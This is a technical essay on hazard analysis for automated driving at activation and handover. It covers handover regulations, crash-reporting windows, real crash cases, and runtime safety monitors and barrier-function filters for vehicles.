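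On the other position, the analysis ends only when a person or a fallback has stable control, because the function's last commands determine the speed, heading and position from which the next controller starts. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide might be travelling at 130 km/h in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane, in a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. If the function releases the steering and the wheels straighten, the car drifts outwards by about d²/(2r), where d is the distance travelled and r the radius, and crosses the lane marking after about 1.2 seconds. Few people who were not already holding the wheel could prevent that, and it would be odd to call the result a manual driving error.

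Drivers may also need time to regain steady control after they take the wheel. In a simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after automation switched off to stabilise their position in the lane. At 130 km/h, a car covers roughly 1.3 to 1.4 km in that time. Steering was steadier when the handover came at a regular interval than when it depended on how long the driver had looked away.

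Critics of this position can reasonably object that "stable control" is vague. If it means 40 seconds of smooth steering, the function's developers would be responsible for mistakes that an alert driver makes half a minute after taking over. That definition might also encourage developers to build systems that delay handing over control.

The positions differ less than they seem to if the team analyses the switch-off signal as a command. The context then includes the driver's state, so even an analysis that ends at the signal will cover releasing the steering to someone who is not looking. The Have Leash analysis had no table for this command, so by ending early it left out more than it had to. An analysis that ends at the signal still leaves out later duties, such as continuing the warning, taking control back if nobody steers, or holding the car on a slope.

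For a function that hands over a moving vehicle, the later boundary seems the better default if the team can check when it has been reached. A workable definition has three conditions: a named person or controller is giving commands, they can recover the vehicle from its current state, and no takeover warning is unanswered. Engineers can measure the first and third. They can calculate the second as they do the recoverable states for activation, but with the person's reaction time and abilities. The driver may still be steering poorly at that point, so the team should pass this on as a stated assumption to whoever analyses manual driving.

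### The autopilot rule: transients and alerts

The US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.1329 governs the flight guidance system on transport aircraft, which includes the autopilot and automatic thrust. It sets requirements both for switching the system on and for switching it off.

Several of them limit the transient, a disturbance of the controls or flight path that does not fit the crew's inputs or the conditions outside. For example, an autopilot may hold a steady correction to counter the effect of ice on one wing. When it disengages, the correction disappears and the aircraft rolls.

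| Event | Largest transient allowed |
|---|---|
| Engaging the system, or switching a mode or sensor | Minor |
| Disengaging in normal conditions | Minor |
| Disengaging in rare normal or non-normal conditions | Significant |

A minor transient does not significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can deal with it easily. A significant transient may injure people, though not fatally, and recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

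After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visible and audible warning that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. The rule applies even when a pilot commanded the disengagement, which is sensible because the other pilot may not have noticed it. Loss of automatic thrust requires only a caution, a lower level of alert. The system must also show its current mode by some means other than the position of a selector switch.

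Each pilot must have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent. Manufacturers must assess what happens if the autopilot fails to disengage on command, using the same system safety rule that governs the FHA. The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot overpowers it.

The rule does not require the system to check that a pilot has taken over. For malfunctions, it assumes that the pilot starts to correct the flight path within a reasonable time. That assumption is fair for two trained people in a cockpit, but much weaker for a driver who was allowed to watch a film.

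### UN Regulation 157 and the ten-second warning

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, a Level 3 function. It dates from 2020 and first applied up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Its handover works as follows:

1. The system issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and continues to drive.
2. It makes the warning stronger after four seconds at the latest.
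3. If the driver takes hold of the wheel and the system confirms that the driver is attentive, the system deactivates.
4. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car, aiming for no more than 4 m/s² of braking.
5. When the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car does not move again without input from the driver.

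After a severe failure, the system may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. For an event it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop the car before the event if the driver does not respond.

At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car travels 361 metres during a ten-second warning. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres (v²/(2 × 4)).

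| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A map can show the end of a motorway 524 metres ahead, but not a fog bank. If the system first detects the fog at 150 metres, the car enters it after about four seconds. If the car does not slow down, it will travel another 211 metres in the fog before the ten-second warning ends. The system may reduce speed during the warning, but it is still driving outside its operational design domain. An analyst who assumes that the function is active only inside its domain would leave out this stretch of road, where the function is least reliable and the driver is not yet ready.

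### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the rules as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a common text that countries can write into national law, whether their manufacturers certify their own vehicles or need approval first. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The technical requirements are the same in both, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a software vendor's summary.

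UN News expected entry into force in about a month, but the formal notice for Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July, sets a longer timetable. Under the notice, the text is still a draft and will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object. GTR 26 is not binding in a country until that country adopts it. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States almost certainly will not copy it into its regulations.

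Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One of the drafting group's chairs said the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case.

The safety case is an assurance case for the claim that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain, show how it found and reduced the hazards, and support its claims with simulation, track tests and road tests. The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

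Carmakers and consumer advocates both criticised this approach in comments on the draft. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that nobody can yet measure the competent and careful driver and that the draft does not state how many test scenarios are enough. Consumer Reports (2026) feared that without independent assessment a safety case becomes a paper exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe. Both objections apply to handovers, because a manufacturer's claim that drivers take over safely depends on which drivers and situations it chose to test.

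The rules distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from features that do not. For features with a fallback user, the draft required the system to assess continuously whether that person was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance wanted clearer definitions and pointed out that driver monitors work less well in some lighting and with some glasses. AUTOCRYPT explains that if the person is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to the kind of stop that the new rules call a "mitigated risk condition".

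In May 2026, a month before the vote, the drafting group listed deactivation among the existing items that needed amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a set of proposals that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council then submitted for the group's October meeting.

| Issue | Problem with the June text | Proposed change |
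|---|---|---|
| Start of a system-initiated deactivation | No clear definition | An advance notice to get ready does not count as the start |
| Request by the user | Can be misread as an order to start deactivating whenever the user asks | A feature without a fallback user starts only if the system can assess the user as available to drive |
| Control during the procedure | No method for the transfer | The system keeps safe control until the end, gives it up gradually as the user takes over, and may increase it again if the vehicle responds unsafely |
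| Evidence that the user is ready | Relies on contact with the steering wheel and gaze towards one relevant area | The user can reach the controls, looks at the areas that matter and has responded appropriately |

The proposals would also require a visible signal and a sound or vibration throughout the procedure, with stronger warnings if the user does not re-engage. When the procedure starts, the car would stop films and other distractions that it permits only during automated driving. If the user is still not ready when the time runs out, the system would end the procedure and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had requested the deactivation, the system could instead resume driving as before, and it would have to tell the user promptly why the deactivation had ended.

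These changes would put the later of the two boundaries into law, because the system would have duties until someone else is demonstrably in control. They also carry a new risk, because a driver who swerves around a child may produce the kind of vehicle response that the system classifies as unsafe, and the system would then steer harder against the driver. The proposal permits this intervention but does not require it, so each manufacturer would need to analyse it as a separate unsafe control action.

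Some deactivations will come at awkward moments whatever the wording. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows the function to respond to instructions from the police or other road safety agents by handing over to the fallback user. The driver would then take over while working out why an officer is signalling. A successor group is due to first meet on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

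### After the vehicle has stopped

The UN rules specify when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not how the vehicle should reach it or where it should end up. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly in the traffic lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. These places differ greatly in risk. A car that stops in the left lane of an unlit motorway has completed its fallback, but a lorry may still hit it a minute later.

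In its comments in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE reads the rules as requiring every system to aim for a safe and legal stopping place after it leaves its domain. But SAE notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers need not report a completed stop in an unsafe place. In July the drafting group postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a later collision. In September the UK listed further open questions, including what the system must still do after the stop and when the feature deactivates.

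If the function stops the car, the team should continue the analysis until the car is out of the traffic or somebody else has taken charge of it. "Stable control" is not a sufficient end point, because a car stopped in traffic is already stable. iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1* (2024), a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, includes requirements for holding the vehicle at a standstill and resuming operation afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, allows an operator on board to ask the system to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h.

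The 2022 version of the EU regulation, which the Commission amended in March 2026, also avoided handovers in moving vehicles. It allowed vehicles that people could also drive manually to switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill. Under such a rule, a deactivation that comes too early or goes unnoticed leaves the car stationary. The rule does not suit a motorway function, though, because users want to take over at the exit without stopping.

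### Do China's rules differ?

In August 2026 China announced its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), Level 3 systems must monitor whether the driver can take over, and the car must show clearly when automated driving is ready, activated or disengaged. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The safety benchmark is a qualified and attentive human driver, which is nearly the same benchmark as the UN's.

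China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national regulation was based on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Under both, either the driver takes over at the end of an active period or the car brings itself to a safer state. The clearest difference is that China's standard is legally binding from a fixed date in the world's largest car market, while GTR 26 takes effect only where a government adopts it.

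## Do real accidents happen while the function is active, or at the edges?

People who compile crash statistics face the same boundary problem as hazard analysts, because they have to decide which crashes to count against the driving function. A car may hit something while the function is steering, a second after the function deactivates, or half a minute later, when the driver is fully in control.

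### The 30-second rule

In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). A crash falls under the order if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. "Engaged" includes any attempt to switch the system on during that period, even if the attempt failed. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), NHTSA added a definition of "engaged" in its 2023 amendment. The order therefore covers activation and deactivation as well as the active period.

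The crash must also be serious enough to report. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Crashes involving automated driving systems also qualify if a vehicle is towed away. Since the 2025 amendment, a tow-away on its own no longer qualifies a crash involving a Level 2 system, a change that Consumer Reports criticised.

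In May 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, proposed shortening the window from 30 seconds to five, citing UN Regulation 171. NHTSA refused, arguing in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that 30 seconds allows for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about which mode the car is in. It added that a new window would make it harder to compare trends with earlier years. The order stays in its 2025 form for now, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation and has invited more data on the window's length.

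### What would a different window count?

A shorter window excludes only crashes that follow a switch-off or a failed switch-on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the agency's investigation of Tesla Autopilot, has the best figures on how many it would exclude. In 55 of the crashes NHTSA examined in detail, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, and 43 of those crashes came less than five seconds later. A five-second window could therefore exclude up to 12 of the 55 (22%), and a rule that counted only crashes with the system engaged at impact could exclude all 55.

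The UN rule is also broader than the proposal from the carmakers' Alliance suggests. It applies if the system was "on" in the last five seconds before the crash, and under Regulation 171 a system in stand-by is still on. A crash would therefore count even if the function had stopped steering 20 seconds earlier, as long as it stayed in stand-by. The Alliance's proposal uses the same five seconds but requires the system to have been "engaged", so it could exclude that crash.

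A wider window would include more crashes by drivers who are still settling back into driving. The drivers in Merat and colleagues' simulator study needed longer than the US window to steady their steering. But a wider window would also include more coincidental crashes. If a driver switches the function off at a motorway exit and is hit from behind at the first traffic light, the function probably had nothing to do with it. The number of coincidental crashes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the window, while crashes caused by the handover should become rarer with each second. If every report gave the number of seconds between the switch-off and the crash, analysts could choose the window afterwards and estimate the background rate from the later seconds.

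### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts speed to traffic. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022 and numbered it EA22-002.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reviews 16 collisions with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. Data from 11 of the cars showed that no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all 11 had their hands on the wheel.

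Many of these crashes probably happened after deactivation. But the function had steered the car towards a parked vehicle until the last second, which left too little time for any driver to respond. A crash count restricted to the active period might therefore omit these crashes, although an analysis of the same period would cover their cause, which was a failure to respond to a stationary obstacle.

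NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three types.

| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hits something in its path | 143 (57%) | 68 (31%) | 211 | 13 |
| The driver overrides the steering by accident | 55 (22%) | 56 (26%) | 111 | 0 |
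| The car loses grip, for example on a wet road | 53 (21%) | 92 (43%) | 145 | 0 |

The accidental overrides are the clearest evidence of danger at deactivation. When a driver accidentally turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car then held its speed with nobody steering, and usually left the road. This is the "given without the person knowing" entry from the table of unsafe deactivations, made worse because only half of the function switched off. NHTSA tested other carmakers' systems, which suspended lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it.

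Crashes outside the design conditions are harder to assign to either activation or active use. In 2022 NHTSA examined 106 crashes closely and found that in about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be use in conditions that the owner's manual warns about, such as roads with junctions, rain or ice. On a road with junctions, a check at activation might have prevented the crash. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic in Virginia hit a lorry that was turning across its path, and someone died. In rain, such a check might help only if the road was already wet when the driver switched the system on, and the published figures don't separate those crashes from ones where the rain started later.

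Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and reduce confusion about modes. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* and opened another to check whether the remedy worked.

### Ford BlueCruise

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 happened while the function was active, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at 75 and 72 mph, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

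The Philadelphia records also show how the function came to be on.

| Time before the crash | State of BlueCruise | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min 53 s | Stand-by | 77 mph |
| 1 min 47 s | Off | 77 mph |
| 1 min 46 s | Stand-by | 77 mph |
| 1 min 43 s | Active, hands required | 78 mph |
| 1 min 26 s | Active, hands-free | 78 mph |
| 26 s | Active, alert to look at the road | 71 mph |

The driver had been drinking and was well above the speed limit when the system became active, and no activation condition caught either problem. A sign 6,317 feet before the crash site warned of a lower speed limit. The car would have passed it roughly half a minute after hands-free mode began and about a minute before impact. The limit dropped to 45 mph for roadworks, but the car's map still had 55 mph. A perfect check of the road at activation would not have been enough, because the road changed while the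 function was on.

Driver monitoring also failed while the function was active. For the last five seconds before impact, the monitor recorded the driver as attentive, with high confidence. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that she had probably been using her phone. The monitor could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in the same line of sight. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's central screen, and brief glances at the road were enough to reset the distraction timer.

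### The Xiaomi SU7

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui, China, and caught fire. Shen reports on the news site Jiemian that the crash killed three university students. The driver was using Navigate on Autopilot, an assistance feature that steers, changes lanes and controls speed. Xiaomi published part of the car's log two days after the crash. The local authorities opened an investigation, but the figures below come from Xiaomi.

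The car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to brake. Carscoops reports that one second later the driver took over, turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31%. A second after that, the brake was at 38%. The last recorded speed was 97 km/h. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the takeover, while Pandayoo, a less established source, gives a range of one to three seconds.

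If the impact came two to four seconds after the warning, the car covered about 60 to 120 metres in that time. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop from 116 km/h. A perfect emergency stop would therefore have just worked with four seconds' warning, but not with two. Few people brake perfectly one second after a warning, especially at night. Fortune (2025) also reports that the car had issued earlier alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel.

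The crash happened after the function had deactivated and the driver had taken over. It would be counted under a rule that includes crashes within five seconds of deactivation, but not under one that requires the function to be engaged at impact. The function's speed and late warning left the driver almost no room to respond, and the driver never gained stable control. A hazard analysis that ended at the takeover could still find this problem if it treated the warning as a command that can come too late.

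### Cruise and the pull-over manoeuvre

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which had no driver to hand over to. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

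Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month. In its recall notice, the company traced the fault to the software that decides how the car responds after a collision, and the remedy was to make the car stay where it was in such a case. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor collision in a traffic lane, but not when a person is under the car.

An analysis that ended when the fallback began could have found this if the team had treated "pull over" as a control action and asked when giving it would be unsafe. One such context is when someone is trapped under the vehicle, and wrongly classifying the collision as a side impact is the kind of process model flaw that STPA looks for. An analysis that assumed the car was safe once the fallback began would have missed it. Even the first analysis would leave out the movement itself, including what should make the car abandon a pull-over once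 it is under way. The same automated system was driving throughout, so the crash counts under any reporting window.

### Robotaxis in 2026

In 2026, the problem was often that a function stayed active when it should not have. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. As in Philadelphia, roadworks had changed a road where the function normally works.

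NHTSA has also told robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of the way of emergency crews. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out that crews do not bring extra people to drive such a vehicle away. This suggests that some of the cars were standing still. If so, the hazard arose after the function had ended in a way that many analyses would accept as safe.

### Classifying the cases

| Case | State at impact | Class |
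|---|---|---|
| Tesla, emergency vehicles | Off for under a second on average | After deactivation by the clock, inside the active period by cause |
| Tesla, accidental override | Steering off, cruise control on | At deactivation |
| Tesla, loss of grip | Autosteer in use until the car lost grip | Inside the active period, or at activation if the road was already slippery |
| Tesla, rural highway in Virginia | Autopilot in use before the crash | Inside the active period, with a possible cause at activation |
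| Ford, San Antonio | Active | Inside the active period |
| Ford, Philadelphia | Active | Inside the active period, with partial causes at activation |
| Xiaomi SU7 | Off for one to three seconds | After deactivation by the clock, with causes before it |
| Cruise | Automated system still driving | First impact inside the active period, further injury during the fallback |
| Waymo, construction zones | Active (recall, no crash described) | Inside the active period |

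None of the crashes happened at the moment of activation, but a mistake at activation can cause a crash later. A function that starts on the wrong road or with an unfit driver may run without trouble for a minute or an hour before it meets something it can't handle, and the crash is then recorded in the active period. Mistakes at deactivation show up within seconds. Sorting crashes by when they happened will therefore tend to understate activation as a cause.

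### How often do crashes happen at the edges?

Accidental overrides make up 24% of the 467 Tesla crashes that NHTSA sorted. The agency set aside another 131 crashes as indeterminate, so the true share could be anywhere from 19%, if none of those were overrides, to 40%, if all of them were. The mix also depends on how NHTSA found the crashes. Frontal collisions fell from 57% of the earlier set to 31% of the later one, which came from the reporting order. Overrides stayed near a quarter of both sets, which makes their share somewhat more believable, but only for Tesla's design. A car that resumes lane centering after a nudge should have far fewer of these crashes.

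However, all 13 fatal crashes in the three groups were frontal collisions. If the 111 overrides had been as deadly, about seven would have been fatal, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. An analyst with limited time would have good reason to start with obstacles in the active period.

The risk just after a switch-off depends on how often drivers switch the function off, as well as on the share of crashes that happen then. Suppose a quarter of crashes happen in the five seconds after a switch-off, and that drivers switch the function off once per half hour of use. Those five seconds are about 0.3% of the time, so each of them is roughly 120 times as dangerous as an average second of active driving. With ten switch-offs per half hour, the ratio falls to about 12. The crash reports do not include the number of switch-offs, so it is impossible to tell from them which ratio is closer to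 the truth.

Many crashes also never reach the database. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags fire in only 18% of US crashes reported to the police. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from social media two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from investigators after a month. At least 16 of the 35 Level 2 reports Ford filed between July 2021 and December 2025 began with the driver or the driver's representative. Drivers are probably more likely to mention a system that was steering at impact than one they had switched off 20 seconds earlier, so relying on their reports should undercount crashes at the edges. NHTSA also found that companies have mislabelled some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

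NHTSA expects about 3,700 new Level 2 crash reports a year (*Supporting Statements Part A*, 2026). But the agency has declined to collect fleet mileage or near misses through the order, because it uses the reports to spot possible defects, not to compare systems. Without mileage, hours of use or a count of handovers, no one can calculate a crash rate for any part of the cycle, even from thousands of reports.

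## How do monitored limits and recorded violations feed the hazard list?

Crashes are rare, and many never reach a database. An autonomous function comes close to its limits far more often than it crashes, and a monitor that checks those limits can record each occasion. Engineers derive the limits from the hazard list and later use the records to find what the list is missing. The list also needs entries for the monitor itself, which can miss a violation, react late or intervene without cause.

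### From a hazard to a limit

Each hazard gives a constraint, and each constraint gives a value to watch. For example, a wingman must keep a minimum separation from the lead aircraft. Because closing speed matters as well as distance, the value to watch is the distance minus the room the wingman needs to stop closing.

Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, continue this derivation down to individual parts. Their example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver, then brakes in two partial stages and finally brakes fully. A separate speed controller operates the throttle. One chain of reasoning runs as follows:

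1. The hazard is an unsafe distance to the object ahead.
2. The constraint is that the car must always keep a safe distance.
3. An unsafe control action is that the speed controller keeps the throttle on during emergency braking.
4. In one loss scenario, the braking controller brakes but does not update its status signal, so the speed controller does not know about the braking.
5. The constraint on the braking controller is that it must update the signal whenever it brakes.
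6. The monitor checks that the signal is not zero whenever the deceleration exceeds a set value.

The method has three types of monitor. Data monitors check the values that sensors, actuators and controllers produce. Network monitors check that messages arrive intact and on time. Functional monitors check that a controller's output fits its input.

In the first test, the team injected a fault into the status signal. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and after four seconds the distance had fallen to 1.9 metres, below the required 2.4. The braking controller's functional monitor detected the fault well before that. The speed controller's monitor detected nothing because that controller responded correctly to the signal it received, and the network monitor detected nothing because the messages were on time.

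In the second test, a simulated attacker flooded the car's internal network with messages, which delayed the distance and speed data sent to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the problem first. A functional monitor detected it later, when the car was not slowing down even though it was already too close to the object to stop in time.

Both tests support placing monitors close to the possible cause. They are weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unexpected problem, because the team injected faults that its own analysis had predicted. Gautham and colleagues also do not report a false alarm rate, and the controllers in their model follow written rules.

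A learned component can make the last step of the derivation much harder. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless vehicle at a pedestrian crossing. The hazard is a collision after the perception network misses a pedestrian, so engineers would like to monitor the probability of a miss. The vehicle cannot measure that probability because it has no record of the pedestrians it failed to see.

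Schubert and colleagues suggest proxies. One is an estimate of the network's uncertainty, for example from the disagreement between several networks that process the same scene. Others are the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed, which all affect how well perception works. But networks with similar training data may all miss the same pedestrian, so the absence of an alarm from a monitor based on disagreement is only weak evidence of safety.

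### Filtering, switching and latched designs

A monitor may only warn someone, but in run time assurance it also changes what the vehicle does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), describes a mechanism that sits between the main controller and the vehicle and does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can therefore use it with a neural network that they cannot verify, and they can retrain the network without verifying the mechanism again.

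There are three common designs:

- A **filtering** design changes the controller's command by as little as safety allows.
- A **switching** design replaces the command with a prepared manoeuvre, such as full braking, and returns control as soon as the danger has passed.
- A **latched** design also switches to a prepared manoeuvre, but keeps control until a separate release condition holds, for example until a person has checked the problem.

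A switching design can "chatter". If a network keeps accelerating towards an obstacle, the mechanism brakes until the car is safe, then returns control to the network, which accelerates again. The cycle repeats many times a second, wearing out the brakes and alarming the passengers. Latching prevents this, but it takes the function away for longer. Auto GCAS, the fighter aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, latches until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

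### The barrier condition

A filtering design needs a rule for which commands are safe. The usual one is the barrier condition. At every moment, the filter chooses the command u_act that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in U, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed.
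- u is a possible command, and U is the set of commands that the vehicle can carry out.
- u_des is the command that the main controller wants, and u_act is the one that the filter sends on.
- ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared size of the change that the filter makes.
- h(x) is the margin to the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside.
- L_f h(x) is the rate at which the margin changes when the command is zero.
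- L_g h(x) u is the additional rate of change that the command causes.
- α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin grows.

The first two terms of the condition add up to the margin's rate of change. At the edge of the safe set, α(h(x)) is zero, so the filter allows only commands that do not shrink the margin, and the vehicle cannot leave the set. Further inside, the margin may shrink, but the permitted rate falls as the vehicle nears the edge.

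Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at 5 m/s². Its margin h is the distance d to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, so h = d − v²/10. The command u is the acceleration, which is negative during braking. The margin changes at the rate −v − vu/5. If the designers choose α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ 5 × (0.5h/v − 1).

The table gives the result when the network commands a steady 20 m/s, so u_des is zero. Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 20 m/s.

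| Distance | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | Filter sends | Switching design sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter starts braking gently just inside 80 metres, while the switching design does not brake until 40 metres and then brakes as hard as it can. If the network had already commanded braking at 3 m/s² at 60 metres, the filter would have left that command unchanged. Designers can delay the filter's braking by choosing a steeper α. With α(h) = 2h, the filter would not start to brake until 50 metres, and would then brake harder.

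Finding h is the difficult part. Distance to the obstacle alone does not work here, because its rate of change depends on speed and not directly on acceleration, so the command does not appear in the condition. The safe set must also contain only recoverable states, or sometimes no command will satisfy the condition. The tutorial recommends a backup controller for that case.

The guarantee applies to a model of the vehicle, and that model may be wrong. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With a switching design that waits until the obstacle is 40 metres away before braking, the car would hit it at about 13 m/s. The assumed braking strength therefore belongs in the hazard list as a possible cause of a collision, even if the filter's code is correct.

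The inequality in the tutorial's printed switching rule is reversed, so the rule has the backup controller take over when the margin is large. Anyone who programs a switching design from the tutorial should check this rule.

### The monitor's own hazards

A monitor that can change or end the network's control is a controller in the sense of STPA. Its commands therefore need the same analysis as the network's, and the Have Leash tables include the envelope monitor for this reason. These illustrative entries treat "trip", the order to switch the function off, as a control action:

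| "Trip" is | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A sensor freezes at a normal value, so the monitor sees no violation | The monitor detects data that are old or implausible |
| Given without cause | Sensor noise switches off the steering in a bend | False trips stay below a set rate, and each one leaves someone in control |
| Given too late | The aircraft reaches the limit with no room left to recover | The limit allows for the time to sense, decide and recover |
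| Ended too soon | The network gets control back and repeats the same command | The monitor releases control only after a separate check |

Some remedies for one hazard make another worse. For example, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This rule prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without the system's protection until the failure is gone.

The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on the consequences of each. The tutorial compares Auto GCAS with lift doors. A door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to make sure it detects almost everyone in the way. In a fighter, a false recovery interrupts the mission, and one pilot said a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

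To set the threshold, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The pilots rated the timing and their anxiety. The designers concluded that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Most thresholds have weaker evidence behind them, but the study measured the comfort of alert pilots, not the accuracy of the terrain map or the sensors.

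Monitors can also conflict. The tutorial describes a modular design that deals with the most urgent violation first. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, it avoids the ground and may cross the fence. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but costs more to develop.

### How often does a monitor trip for no reason?

Suppose a monitor reads the roll angle 50 times a second and trips on any reading beyond the limit. The readings contain normally distributed noise, and the true angle is three standard deviations inside the limit. Each reading then has a 0.135% chance of falling outside it. If the noise is independent between readings, a false trip occurs about every 15 seconds (1/(50 × 0.00135)), which is too often for any crew to work with.

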